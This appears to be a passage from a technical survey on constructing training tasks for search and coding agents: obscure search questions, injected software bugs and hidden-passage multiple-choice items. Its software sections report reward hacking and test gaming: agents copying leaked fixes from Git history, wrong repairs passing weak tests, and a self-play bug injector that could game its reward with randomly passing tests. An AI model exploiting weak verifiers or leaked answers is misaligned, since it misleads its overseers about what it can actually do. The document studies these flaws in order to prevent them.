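Several clues may have the same source. One question described a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses started in Apia in the early 1900s by someone from the hospitality industry. The agent put most of this into one query, and a single search result named Grey Investment Group and mentioned its Samoan base, tourism business and regional assets.

One clue may be enough to find the answer. The answer to another question was a year that met four conditions, involving a refugee convention, a UN agency, a grappling match in South America and the first regular colour programmes on a US television network. The agent searched only for the colour broadcasts, found 1951, and then checked it against the other conditions.

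The question may also contain a ready-made search query. In one case, the agent had to identify a Canadian forestry union leader who had said that the people of his province wanted to work, not protest. It searched for that phrase almost word for word and found Jack Munro's name in the results.

The agent may also already know the answer. Given a question about a Roman conqueror, a boundary river, a naval battle and a legendary queen, the agent proposed Cleopatra before searching. How often this happens depends on the agent. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 could answer up to 28% of BrowseComp questions without searching, while open models built on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%.

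### When the answer first appears

To detect these shortcuts, Deng and colleagues had an agent attempt the questions and recorded three things about each successful search:

- the number of retrieval calls
- the round in which the answer first appeared, either in the results or in the agent's own text
- whether the agent named the answer before any retrieved text contained it

A round is one turn by the agent and can include several calls. To test the third measure, three annotators read 200 searches without knowing how the program had classified them. They found early naming in 89% of the searches the program had flagged and in 3% of the others.

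With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, OpenSeeker's questions took an average of 50.2 retrieval calls, but the answer appeared by round 2.5 on average. Much of the later searching may have been checking or detours. In 20% of successes, the agent named the answer before seeing it in the evidence. OpenSeeker's first filter didn't prevent this, perhaps because a different model knew more, or because a few search results were enough to prompt a good guess.

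The correct answer can appear in a list of results before the agent has any reason to choose it. The round number therefore shows when a shortcut became possible, and it may overstate how often agents used one.

### Closing the shortcuts

FORT, Deng and colleagues' question-writing pipeline, is designed to block all four shortcuts. It starts from an obscure subject in Wikidata, a public database of facts, and favors subjects without an English Wikipedia page. It collects facts about the subject and about things connected to it, up to four steps away. The facts come from different kinds of source, so one page is less likely to confirm several of them. A checker rejects facts about the wrong thing, such as facts about a whole television series when the subject is its third season.

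The pipeline also derives facts that probably no page states outright. For example, it can combine separate records of where two artists played to derive that they played at the same venue. It might also derive that a certain word appears at least three times in a song.

A model selects from these facts ones that reveal little on their own. For Marie Curie, it would choose the fact that she worked at a university in France over the fact that she won Nobel Prizes in two sciences. The question then leaves out the names of intermediate people and places and blurs exact values. For example, 1863 becomes "the second half of the nineteenth century", and 17,921 becomes "a five-digit prime whose digits add up to 20". The description of the prime is useless as a search query but still rules out most other numbers.

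Finally, a search agent tries to answer the draft question. If it succeeds in fewer than 30 calls, the pipeline treats the question as having a shortcut and revises it. If the agent fails, the pipeline checks for ambiguity or excessive blurring. The pipeline revises each draft at most once.

The researchers compared FORT with six open collections of search questions, using 200 questions from each. These are some of the results with a second agent, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, including those for two other collections, InfoSeek and REDSearcher:

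| Questions | Round in which the answer appeared | Retrieval calls | Named before evidence | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORT | 46.9 | 141.0 | 10.7% | 60.5% |
| REDSearcher | 18.7 | 92.1 | 11.8% | 59.5% |
| OpenSeeker | 9.3 | 84.7 | 31.9% | 67.5% |
| InfoSeek | 5.7 | 20.6 | 2.1% | 97.5% |

The agent solved about as many FORT questions as REDSearcher questions, but the answers to FORT questions appeared much later. Early naming was about equally common, at 13 of 121 successes for FORT and 14 of 119 for REDSearcher. InfoSeek has the lowest rate of early naming, but its questions are easy, so a builder needs to look at the measures together. OpenSeeker's figures are all higher with this agent than they were with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The measures depend on the agent as well as the questions, so a builder should only compare sets tested with the same agent.

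In a separate test on 3,000 questions, the researchers removed six of FORT's protections. With all six in place, the agent solved 64.2% of the questions, using 92.3 calls on average, and the answer appeared in round 16.1. Without them, it solved 92.0% with 30.7 calls, and the answer appeared in round 4.5. The researchers also removed three of the protections individually, and the answer appeared earliest, in round 9.3, when they removed blurring.

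### One question repaired and another blurred too far

One FORT draft asked for the director of a film. It described the plot, which involved business schemes and an escalating scam, and mentioned that the composer played a keyboard instrument. It also linked the film's release year to an aviation incident. The test agent found a shortcut, and the pipeline changed three clues:

| Draft | Repaired version |
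|---|---|
| The digits of the running time in minutes add up to 10 | They add up to a multiple of 5 |
| The Soviet Union shot down the target in the incident | A certain country did so during the Cold War |
| The incident originated from a place with four runways | It originated from a certain international airport |

In the draft, the clues about the Soviet Union and the four runways identified the incident, which gave the release year. Few films matched both that year and the running time. The new running-time clue is only a little weaker. Of the running times between 100 and 199 minutes, ten have digits that add up to 10, and twenty have digits that add up to a multiple of 5. The new aviation clues fit far more incidents, so the agent can't get the year from them as easily and has to rely more on the plot and the composer.

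Across all the drafts with shortcuts, revision raised the average number of calls from 28.7 to 55.6 and delayed the answer from round 5.4 to round 12.1. It may also have made some questions ambiguous. Annotators audited 50 successfully revised questions and found that 96% had a unique answer before revision and 92% did afterwards. The difference is only two questions, but it is in the expected direction. Anything that fits an exact clue also fits a truthful blurred version of it, so blurring can add possible answers but can't remove any.

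Another draft was blurred so much that it also fitted an unrelated person. It described a politician who died 61 years after the year of their birth and had served as a minister in "a region". Their party had its headquarters in "a certain European capital" and was the junior partner of another party, founded in "a certain year". The repaired version specified the capital of a federal republic in Central Europe, a founding date in the mid-20th century, and a federated state. The annotators also audited 50 questions that the agent had failed to solve as drafts but solved after revision. Of the drafts, 72% had a unique answer, compared with 90% of the revised questions.

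Suppose a question with two valid answers is used in reinforcement learning. Of eight rollouts, four find the target, two find the other valid answer and two fail. The four that miss the target each receive an advantage of −1.00, so training discourages the two correct searches as strongly as the two failures.

### Looking for a second answer

People who write questions by hand have the same problem. *BrowseComp-ZH* (2025), a Chinese counterpart to BrowseComp, rejected 115 questions because another answer also fitted, and kept 289. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) reports that an original BrowseComp question about an author who later returned to acting mixed up two people with the same name.

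The Glasseek pipeline of Pang and colleagues is designed to ensure a unique answer from the start. Each main clue has to fit several candidates, but only the target may fit all the main clues. Suppose one clue fits Anna, Ben and Carla, a second fits Ben, Carla and Dev, and a third fits Anna, Carla and Dev. Any one clue leaves three people, any two leave two, and all three leave only Carla.

The pipeline then replaces names inside the clues with further clues, forming a tree of clues. The clues directly below an intermediate name may not be enough to identify it, so the agent may have to keep several possibilities in mind until a clue elsewhere in the tree rules out the wrong ones.

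A model draws up the lists of candidates, so it may have missed someone. The pipeline therefore tests the finished question in three ways:

1. One model searches for a different answer that also fits. If it finds one, a repair step restores a clue that rules it out.
2. A strong model solves the question from scratch. It has to reach the target and support its solution with sources.
3. A search agent attempts the question without seeing the target. If it succeeds in too few turns, the repair step removes or weakens the clues that gave the answer away.

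After each repair, a model rewrites the question from the edited tree and the tests start again. The tests must be repeated because a clue that rules out a rival answer may create a shortcut, and removing a shortcut may make a rival answer fit again.

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) describes another way to find rival answers, in which several models propose a broad pool of candidates. *VistaHop* (He, Yue and colleagues, 2026), which builds search questions about images, removes one clue at a time and checks whether the rest still identify the answer. This can expose a clue that is sufficient by itself, because removing any other clue still leaves the answer identifiable. *VistaHop* doesn't treat an agent's failure after a removal as proof that the clue was needed, since the agent may have failed for some other reason.

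All these methods can miss a rival answer that no model produces. When annotators audited FORT's final questions, they found another plausible answer for 6% to 10% of them, depending on the group. A builder can look for the remaining cases during training by manually checking any unexpected answer that several rollouts reach.

### What training on these questions adds

Deng and colleagues didn't use reinforcement learning. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro answer FORT's questions, kept 40,000 successful searches, and trained smaller Qwen models to imitate them. The largest of these models improved on all four benchmarks:

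| Benchmark | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | After training on FORT | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 62.9 | 83.3 | 84.4 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 63.2 | 83.6 | 85.3 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 82.7 | 87.0 | 84.1 |
| WideSearch | 62.3 | 74.1 | 79.1 |

These gains come from both good questions and copying a stronger model, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. To compare questions more directly, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with training sets of 3,000 searches each, all by the same teacher. Training on searches for questions from the open collections, which averaged 100 calls, gave a BrowseComp score of 60.7. Training on searches for FORT questions, with the same average, gave 63.9. This is the best evidence that the questions themselves help, but the difference is only 3.2 points, compared with a headline gain of 20.4, and the researchers ran BrowseComp only once for each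 model.

Scores from different papers are hard to compare. Deng and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen3.5-9B at 57.4 on BrowseComp, while Pang and colleagues measured it at 18.3. Agents can also find copies of the benchmark's answers online. When Pang and colleagues blocked the sites that host them, one agent's accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.3%.

Glasseek provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning, which Pang and colleagues applied after a first stage of imitation. Reinforcement learning raised their 9-billion-parameter model's score on BrowseComp from 55.5% to 61.6%. An ordinary version of the algorithm had lowered the score to 47.0%, because long searches often exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once. The successful version summarised the search so far whenever the text grew too long, and weighted the training so that splitting a search into more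 pieces didn't make it count for more. Backward-written questions can therefore supply a useful reward for search, but the training procedure has to handle searches this long.

*Search More, Think Less* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026) also combines imitation with reinforcement learning. Its pipeline builds each question outward from a fixed answer and revises the question for up to five rounds if a model can infer the answer too early. During reinforcement learning, a judge gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The team also used the same networks of facts to write open-ended research questions, which call for a report and have no single answer to withhold. GPT-5 wrote reports for these questions, and the team filtered them with fixed rules and a judge, then trained its model to imitate the ones that passed.

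## Breaking working code and withholding the repair

Unlike backward-written search questions, software tasks don't need a unique answer. The builder starts with working code, damages it and asks the policy for a repair. Most established projects include tests, small programs that run parts of the code and check the results. If the damage makes some tests fail, those tests can serve as the verifier.

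Suppose an online shop charges 5 dollars for shipping, but ships orders of 50 dollars or more for free:

```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 5
```

The builder changes `>=` to `>` in a function that calculates shipping, and a test that expects free shipping on an order of exactly 50 dollars now fails. The policy can restore the original line or write `return 5 if total < 50 else 0`. Both repairs earn the reward because the tests check only what the function returns. The builder withholds the original line but doesn't need to compare the repair with it.

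### Perturbing code until a test fails

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) made 50,137 tasks from 128 Python projects. For each project, an agent installed the code and got its tests running, and a person checked the setup. Programs and language models then damaged the code in several ways. The pipeline kept a damaged version only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. A language model could then write a bug report from the damage and a failing test. The collection cost about $1,360 and took about 20 hours of human work.

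To compare the methods, the researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 bugs of each kind. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate 507 of the successful repairs for each kind. The last column shows its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and requests from 12 Python projects:

| How the bug was made | Attempts that broke a test | Median lines changed | Score after training |
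|---|---|---|---|
| A model adds an error to a function on request | 56.0% | 3 | 5.7% |
| A model rewrites a function from its description | 35.0% | 24 | 8.8% |
| A program applies random edits, such as removing a loop | 40.2% | 5 | 8.6% |
| A model undoes a past change to the project | 33.8% | 14 | 9.2% |

Asking a model to add an error broke tests most often but produced the worst training data. The other three scores are too close to rank, since each has a margin of error of about 1.7 points. When a model rewrites a function, it sees only the function's name, inputs and description. It isn't asked to add a bug, so any errors are unintentional.

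### Bugs by request and bugs by accident

Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025), in *BugPilot*, looked for accidental errors on a larger scale. Working in the same 128 projects, they used a method called FeatAdd, in which they told an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 to think up a new feature and add it without breaking anything. If a test failed afterwards, the code became a task. For comparison, they used a method called BugInstruct, in which they told the agent to introduce a subtle bug on purpose.

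They compared both with SWE-smith and with R2E-Gym, whose bugs come from reversing changes that human programmers made:

| | R2E-Gym | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.5% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Solved by GPT-5 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Solved by GPT-4o | 32.8% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |
| Average files changed | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
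| Average size of the change, in tokens | 353 | 598 | 435 | 4,376 |

The accidental bugs were the hardest for the two stronger models, though GPT-4o did worse on the requested bugs. Some of the difficulty may come from the amount of new code. The average change in SWE-bench Verified is 394 tokens long and touches 1.2 files, while the average change behind a FeatAdd bug is about eleven times as long.

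The researchers also had a language model sort the bugs by type. FeatAdd's bugs were the most evenly spread across types, in a mix similar to the human-made bugs. SWE-smith's skewed towards faulty logic and conditions. BugInstruct's were mostly inconsistent stored data and accidental changes to shared data, but its prompt had suggested such bugs, so a different prompt might have given a wider range.

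For the training comparison, Sonwane and colleagues first had Qwen3-32B imitate 5,621 successful repairs of R2E-Gym and SWE-smith bugs. This raised its score on SWE-bench Verified from 25.0% to 49.9%. They then continued training in different ways:

| Further training | Score |
|---|---|
| About 1,200 more R2E-Gym repairs | 50.7% |
| About 1,200 more SWE-smith repairs | 50.5% |
| About 1,200 BugInstruct repairs | 49.9% |
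| About 1,200 FeatAdd repairs | 51.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs | 52.4% |

The reinforcement learning run made 25 updates, each using eight attempts at each of 64 bugs. The best model, FrogBoss, was instead trained to imitate a combined set of about 9,000 repairs of some 3,000 bugs. It scored 54.6%.

These scores are averages of three runs, and FeatAdd's lead over the same number of SWE-smith repairs is only 1.4 points. With a 14-billion-parameter model, imitating FeatAdd repairs lowered the score from 41.1% to 40.4%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 42.2%. Accidental bugs seem to be slightly better training material.

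### One model that breaks and repairs

Both methods rely on a stronger model to demonstrate repairs, except in BugPilot's reinforcement learning stage. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a single 32-billion-parameter model that makes the bugs and learns to fix them. The model starts with a project's code and the software needed to run it, but no bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

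1. As the injector, the model explores the project and works out how to run its tests. It writes one script to run them and another to read the results.
2. It writes a bug patch, a file of changes that damages the code. Its prompt tells it either to delete substantial pieces of code or to undo past improvements, while keeping the program runnable.
3. It writes a second patch that deletes or weakens the tests that would catch the bug. The damaged project now resembles a real one whose tests have missed something.
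4. A program checks the task. Enough tests must pass on the original code, enough of those must fail after the damage, and weakening the tests must make some of the failures disappear. The program also restores each damaged file separately. If restoring a file doesn't make any failing test pass, the file contributed nothing to the bug, and the program rejects the task.
5. As the solver, the model receives the damaged code and the weakened tests. Instead of a bug report, it gets the second patch in reverse, which shows the missing tests and therefore the behaviour it has to restore.
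6. The verifier puts the original test files back before running them, so the solver gains nothing by editing tests. The solver earns 1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.
7. A failed repair can become a harder task. The solver's faulty changes stay in the code, and a new attempt starts from there. The researchers allow only one such round, because further rounds would be more likely to repeat existing bugs.

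The injector's reward depends on $s$, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the task fails the checks} \\ -0.8 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - 1.8s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The injector receives a reward of 0.775 for a bug that the solver fixes once in eight attempts, and 0.1 for one that it fixes four times. This pushes the injector towards bugs that are hard but possible to fix. In practice, rewarding the injector just for passing the checks worked almost as well. The researchers suspect that the injector can't learn enough about how to adjust a bug from a single noisy success rate.

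Wei and colleagues started with CWM-sft, a version of Meta's Code World Model from before its reinforcement learning stage. Self-play raised its score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 7.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of 731 problems. The researchers put the standard error of a comparison on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 points. They also trained the same model by reinforcement learning on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected, using the same projects and settings. The self-play model stayed ahead of this baseline throughout training. Both benchmarks describe problems in ordinary language, which the self-play tasks never did, so the improvement didn't come just from practice with the test format.

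The kind of damage mattered here too. When simply asked for bugs, the injector settled on one-line changes such as turning `var = 0` into `var = 1`, and training on these worked worst. Deleting code worked better, and mixing deletions with reversals of earlier improvements worked best. Training a solver only on bugs saved from earlier self-play worked less well than continuing to make new ones.

Wei and colleagues point out that a clever enough injector could defeat the scheme by writing a test that passes at random 20% of the time. This would earn the injector a good reward indefinitely and teach the solver nothing. To prevent this, they recommend using varied real code and stopping self-play before the injector drifts far from its instructions.

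### A valid task with a bad verifier

The rule that doing nothing should score 0 and submitting the target should score 1 applies here too. *UI-Mate* writes it in terms of a starting state $\mathcal{E}_0$, a reference end state $\mathcal{E}^*$ and a verifier $R$:

$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

The tests for a damaged program must reject the damaged code and accept the original. This rule removes tasks that are already solved or that no repair can solve, but it checks the tests on only two of the many versions of the code that a policy might produce.

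Suppose the shop has tests for orders of 20, 50 and 80 dollars. The damaged function fails at 50 and the original passes all three, so the task is valid. But a policy that writes `total > 49` also passes all three, even though its code ships an order of 49.50 for free. Tests can also be too strict. A test that checks the exact wording of an error message the bug report never mentions will reject a good repair that words the message differently.

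*UI-Mate* uses two probes to try to break the scoring rule. One changes a successful end state into a plausible but wrong one, which the verifier should reject. The other reaches the goal in a different legitimate way, which the verifier should accept. In the shop example, `total > 49` is a suitable wrong repair and the version with `total < 50` a suitable alternative.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 21,099 tasks from three public collections to find out how often tests accept wrong repairs. In 17,861 of them, the tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the reference repair. An agent then wrote plausible wrong repairs and scored them with the tests. In 5,351 of those 17,861 tasks, or 30%, a wrong repair earned full reward. In another 1,233, the tests required behaviour that the task description didn't mention. Most of the tasks in the study came from real changes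 to projects, so the rates for injected bugs may differ.

The researchers strengthened the tests for most of the 5,351 tasks and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4,889 of them, once with the old tests and once with the new. The model reached 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 updates with the new tests, but never got above 55.5% in 350 updates with the old ones. Training still looked more successful under the old tests, partly because they accepted some wrong repairs. By update 250, the model had passed 40.9% of the tasks in all eight attempts under the old tests, compared with 29.0% under the new ones.

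Passing the tests is also a lower standard than a human maintainer would apply (METR, *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main*, 2026).

### What the damage leaves behind

Software projects usually keep their history in Git, a program that stores every saved change, or *commit*. Tasks that come from real bugs start from an old version of the project, and the fix is in a later commit. If the builder leaves the history in place, an agent can look the fix up:

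- Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on 60 SWE-Bench Pro problems with the history and the internet available. It used leaked material in 19 of them and solved 65%. With both routes closed, it solved 50%.
- In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), removing later commits lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark from 57.5% to 50.6%. Several other models hardly changed, because they rarely looked at the history.
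- *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made the same change for eight models on another benchmark. No score rose, and the largest fall was 8.0 points.

Removing only the later commits isn't always enough. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent repairing a fault in a web security library. The report hinted that the fault had occurred before, so the agent searched the history for the earlier fix and copied it almost line for line. The older history is an even bigger problem with injected bugs because it contains the undamaged code. The remedy is to replace the whole history with a single commit of the damaged project, as Wei and colleagues do.

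An agent with internet access could still download the original code. A policy may also have memorised it, since SWE-smith uses popular public projects. The risk from memorisation is greatest when a bug deletes a whole function, because the policy might reproduce the function from memory.

The way a bug is injected can reveal it. *BuggyMLE* (2026) injects bugs into machine learning code and rates their realism from 1 to 5. The bugs rated 1 are open sabotage with invented comments to justify it. Wei and colleagues forbid their injector to leave comments that mention the bug or contain the correct code. Even without such hints, a policy trained on thousands of swapped operators could learn to look for swapped operators, which would help little with other types of bugs.

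The bug report can also reveal too much. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave a model three descriptions of the same task, keeping the code and tests the same. The model never succeeded when the description left out details of the required behaviour. It always succeeded when the description named the faulty class and method, the input that failed and the resulting error. When the description specified the behaviour precisely but didn't say where to look, the model succeeded 50% of the time. *SWE-Hub* (2026) tries to prevent such leaks by having a separate agent write reports that describe only the symptoms.

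### Comparing injected and historical bugs

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether injected bugs look different from real ones in *WITNESSGYM*. In their pipeline, an agent adds bugs of ten specified types to six Java projects, in code that an existing test runs. The pipeline keeps a bug only if the test exposes it.

The researchers paired 700 of these bugs with 700 historical ones from the same projects, matched by the size of the change. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, saw each pair without labels and chose the patch that looked more realistic. They picked the historical one 51.6% and 52.1% of the time, close to chance. To check that the judges could detect artificial code, the researchers added conspicuous artifacts to 100 of the injected patches. The judges then picked the historical patch 92.0% and 84.5% of the time.

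This is good evidence that a requested bug can look natural. But the judges saw only the patches, without the surrounding project, and matching by size removed a difference that was very large in BugPilot. The test also compared individual bugs, so a collection could pass it and still have too many bugs of one type.

*SWE-at-Scale* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to make bugs by showing it 13,407 real fixes in reverse. Three software engineers compared synthetic bugs with real ones and chose which they would be more likely to meet at work. They chose the synthetic bug 61.2% of the time for the best version of this method, 51.8% for the best version of SWE-smith's function rewriting, and much less often for bugs that a model added on request. If they had been unable to tell the two apart, they would have chosen the synthetic bug about half the time, so 61.2% suggests that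 the synthetic bugs seemed more typical than real ones, not that they closely resembled them. FeatAdd's bugs also seemed realistic, but the method often failed to produce a usable one.

Small mechanical edits seem easier to spot than bugs in code written by a language model. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve models reviewed hardware designs containing either a bug from model-written code or a single changed operator. They missed 28 of 504 bugs from the model-written code and 9 of 504 changed operators.

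Evidence on whether real tasks train better is mixed. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on SWE-smith gave slightly worse results than fine-tuning on SWE-Gym, a much smaller set of real tasks. But Wei and colleagues' self-play tasks and Kim and colleagues' synthetic tasks both did better than human ones. Kim and colleagues had a model write about 1,500 tasks with hidden solutions and tests, adjusting their difficulty as training progressed. Reinforcement learning on these took a 4-billion-parameter model to 61.5% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 48.0% to 53.4% for real tasks. However, Liu and colleagues reached 62.0% with the same base model on 3,606 unmodified R2E-Gym tasks, mainly by fixing problems in the training software. A comparison between synthetic and real bugs can therefore depend heavily on how well the training works.

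## Hiding a passage and offering a choice of completions

A builder can score a repaired program by running tests on it. Text can't be run, so a builder who cuts a few sentences out of a chemistry textbook needs another way to score what the policy puts in the gap. Golden Goose, the method Lu and colleagues applied to the ammonia passage, offers the missing text alongside several wrong versions, called *distractors*. The policy picks an option by letter, and the verifier only has to check whether the letter is correct.

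### From a textbook or web page to a question

The method has five steps, and GPT-5 carried out the first three:

1. Prepare the source. A worked solution can go in unchanged. From a messy web page, the model extracts or summarises a passage of about 100 to 600 words, or returns nothing if the page has no educational value.
2. Choose several consecutive steps that matter to the reasoning and replace them with a mask.
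3. Write at least ten distractors that resemble the removed text in style and length but are wrong.
4. Shuffle the removed text in among the distractors.
5. Show the policy the passage and the options, and reward it only for choosing the removed text.

Lu and colleagues used about 600,000 questions and answers from an olympiad mathematics forum, many of them proofs, and 650,000 from nearly 12,000 university textbooks. They also used programming problems that had no tests. From these sources they built GooseReason, a set of over 700,000 tasks. They made another 180,000 tasks from web pages about cybersecurity. The surrounding text on those pages sometimes revealed the missing part, so they dropped any question that the policy answered correctly in all 16 attempts.

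### Why nine options

An alternative is to have the policy write the missing text and a judge compare it with the original. Lu and colleagues tried this on their mathematics tasks with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through extensive RLVR. The model failed every attempt on over 83% of the problems, mainly because it ignored the gap and solved the whole problem from the beginning. They describe this as a strong tendency of reasoning models, particularly those with extensive reinforcement learning. Free-form prediction can still work in other settings, as the next section describes.

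With three options, most problems became too easy, because the policy could look for flaws in the wrong ones. In the ammonia question, one distractor is NH₃ → NH₄⁺ + e⁻, which has three hydrogen atoms on the left and four on the right. Another produces O²⁻ and loses a hydrogen atom. A policy can reject both by counting atoms, without reading the passage. Only the third, NH₃ + OH⁻ ⇌ NH₂⁻ + H₂O, tests whether the policy has followed the chemistry, because it balances but uses up hydroxide that is needed in the next line of the passage.

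With nine options, over 70% of the problems had both successes and failures in 16 attempts, which Lu and colleagues treat as the useful range of difficulty. But a policy that guessed at random would also get mixed results on about 85% of nine-option questions, since the chance of at least one success and one failure in 16 guesses is 1 − (1/9)¹⁶ − (8/9)¹⁶. The 70% figure therefore shows that the tasks produce a training signal, but it is weaker evidence than results after training that the signal rewards good reasoning.

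### Training after the old problems run out

Lu and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 136,000 older RLVR problems until it stopped improving. They then continued in two ways, with the older problems alone or with GooseReason added:

| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.21 | 42.63 | 60.26 |
| 333 steps on the older problems | 71.65 | 53.46 | 64.39 |
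| 156 further steps on the older problems | 70.36 | 53.89 | 62.87 |
| 270 further steps with GooseReason added | 73.83 | 55.70 | 66.79 |

The last two rows aren't a fair comparison, because the GooseReason run had 114 more steps. Two other experiments are better matched. The researchers trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 1,100 more GPU hours on each kind of data. With GooseReason it gained 2.71 points in mathematics, 2.12 in coding and 3.48 in science, compared with 0.63, 0.95 and 0.13 on the older problems alone. They also trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct from scratch for 200 steps, and the model trained on the mixture with GooseReason scored higher at the same number of steps.

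Some of this benefit probably comes from new problems of any kind. RLVE, a set of programs that generate new puzzles, was also highly effective in mathematics with a similar amount of computing. In science it added only 0.62 points, which supports using textbooks where programs can't generate the problems. However, the science test, GPQA Diamond, is normally multiple-choice, so the mathematics and coding gains are better evidence that the training helps when there are no options to choose from.

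The cybersecurity results have the same weakness. After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average over three tests rose from 74.55 to 78.99. Over three-quarters of that gain came from one test, CTI-MCQ, where the score rose from 63.44 to 73.79. The model gained 2.27 points on CyberMetric and 0.70 on SecEval. CTI-MCQ and CyberMetric are both multiple-choice, so part of the improvement may come from practice at choosing between options. Training on hidden passages from an unrelated field would help show how much, but Lu and colleagues don't report such a run.

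### The same tasks in other languages

The verifier checks only whether the chosen option is correct, so a builder can translate a task without changing how it is scored. *From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* uses this to train models in languages with little specialist material.

The process started with English documents on medicine and cybersecurity. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, extracted a passage and chose the text to hide. A program then checked that this text appeared in the passage, so the model could not paraphrase the answer. In a separate call, the model wrote distractors to make nine options. This produced 365,762 English tasks.

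A second model translated each task and made versions that mixed the two languages. In some, the passage was in English and the options were in Korean, or the reverse. In others, the passage itself switched between languages. The researchers compared these with ordinary translated tasks, using three models of about 3 billion parameters. The scores below are averages over tests in the target language:

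| Tasks used in training | Korean medicine, Qwen2.5 | Korean medicine, Llama 3.2 | Korean security, SmolLM3 | Swahili security, SmolLM3 | Hindi security, SmolLM3 | Japanese security, SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General tasks only | 35.0 | 22.7 | 50.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 | 59.2 |
| General and English | 35.0 | 26.6 | 54.6 | 40.9 | 58.9 | 59.9 |
| General and target language | 35.2 | 26.3 | 58.5 | 42.0 | 59.9 | 60.6 |
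| General and both languages, in separate tasks | 35.0 | 27.8 | 55.8 | 41.3 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| As above, plus mixed-language tasks | 35.9 | 28.3 | 61.5 | 42.8 | 61.5 | 61.8 |

The mixed-language tasks gave the best average in all six columns, though their lead over the next best was under 1 point in three of them. The largest lead, in Korean cybersecurity, remained when the researchers repeated the training with three random seeds. In that setting, switching languages within the passage helped more than putting the options in another language, and doing both helped most. The cybersecurity tests were machine translations of English ones, while two of the Korean medical tests were written in Korean.

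Hidden-passage questions made up 60% of the training prompts. The rest were science and mathematics problems and general instructions, which the researchers included to stop the models from overfitting to the multiple-choice format. They found training on the mixture more stable than training on hidden-passage questions alone.

### Rewards for wrong reasoning

A policy can misunderstand the passage and still pick the right option. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, express the chance of this as

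$$\Pr[\text{correct choice} \mid \text{wrong reasoning}] = (1-\lambda)\,s + \frac{\lambda}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $\lambda$ is the weight of random guessing. The quantity $s$ is the chance that the policy picks the right option when it isn't guessing, even though its reasoning is wrong. Weak distractors make $s$ large, because the right option is the only one that looks sensible.

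Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5. The chance of an undeserved reward is then:

| Options | Weak distractors, s = 0.6 | Strong distractors, s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 0.36 | 0.11 |

Going from three options to nine lowers the chance by 0.11 in both columns. Improving the distractors lowers it by 0.25 in both rows. With weak distractors, no number of options can bring it below 0.30. (In practice the two aren't independent, since an added option may be the one that the policy falls for.)

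Suppose one of eight rollouts reasons correctly and seven don't. With nine options and weak distractors, about 2.5 of the seven are still rewarded on average, so most of the reward goes to bad reasoning. With strong distractors, the average is about 0.7.

Guo and colleagues also measured the rate of these undeserved rewards. They used a language model to find correct choices with faulty reasoning, and people checked its judgments. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the rate from 24.1% to 9.5%. On a different set of questions, replacing weak distractors (by a method described below) cut it from 26.0% to 11.0%. Some developers, including the makers of Kimi k1.5, avoid the problem by discarding multiple-choice questions or converting them to open ones.

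### More options or better ones

Fewer undeserved rewards might be expected to mean better training, but the effect of adding options was small. Guo and colleagues took 9,417 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and made versions with two, four, six and eight options by removing distractors at random. They trained a model on each version and tested it on all five. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

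| Options in training | Tested with 2 options | Tested with 10 options | Average of all five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80.27 | 52.44 | 63.06 |
| 4 | 79.95 | 56.19 | 65.46 |
| 6 | 79.57 | 57.87 | 66.06 |
| 8 | 76.76 | 58.17 | 65.89 |
| 10 | 76.98 | 58.61 | 65.78 |

Training with more than four options hardly changed the average, and Qwen2-7B had its best average with four. Performance was generally best when training and test questions had the same or nearly the same number of options, partly because the models learned the layout. After training on two-option questions, they chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even when the correct answers were spread evenly from A to J. Mixing different numbers of options in training gave Llama an average of 66.02, almost as good as training with the best single number of options.

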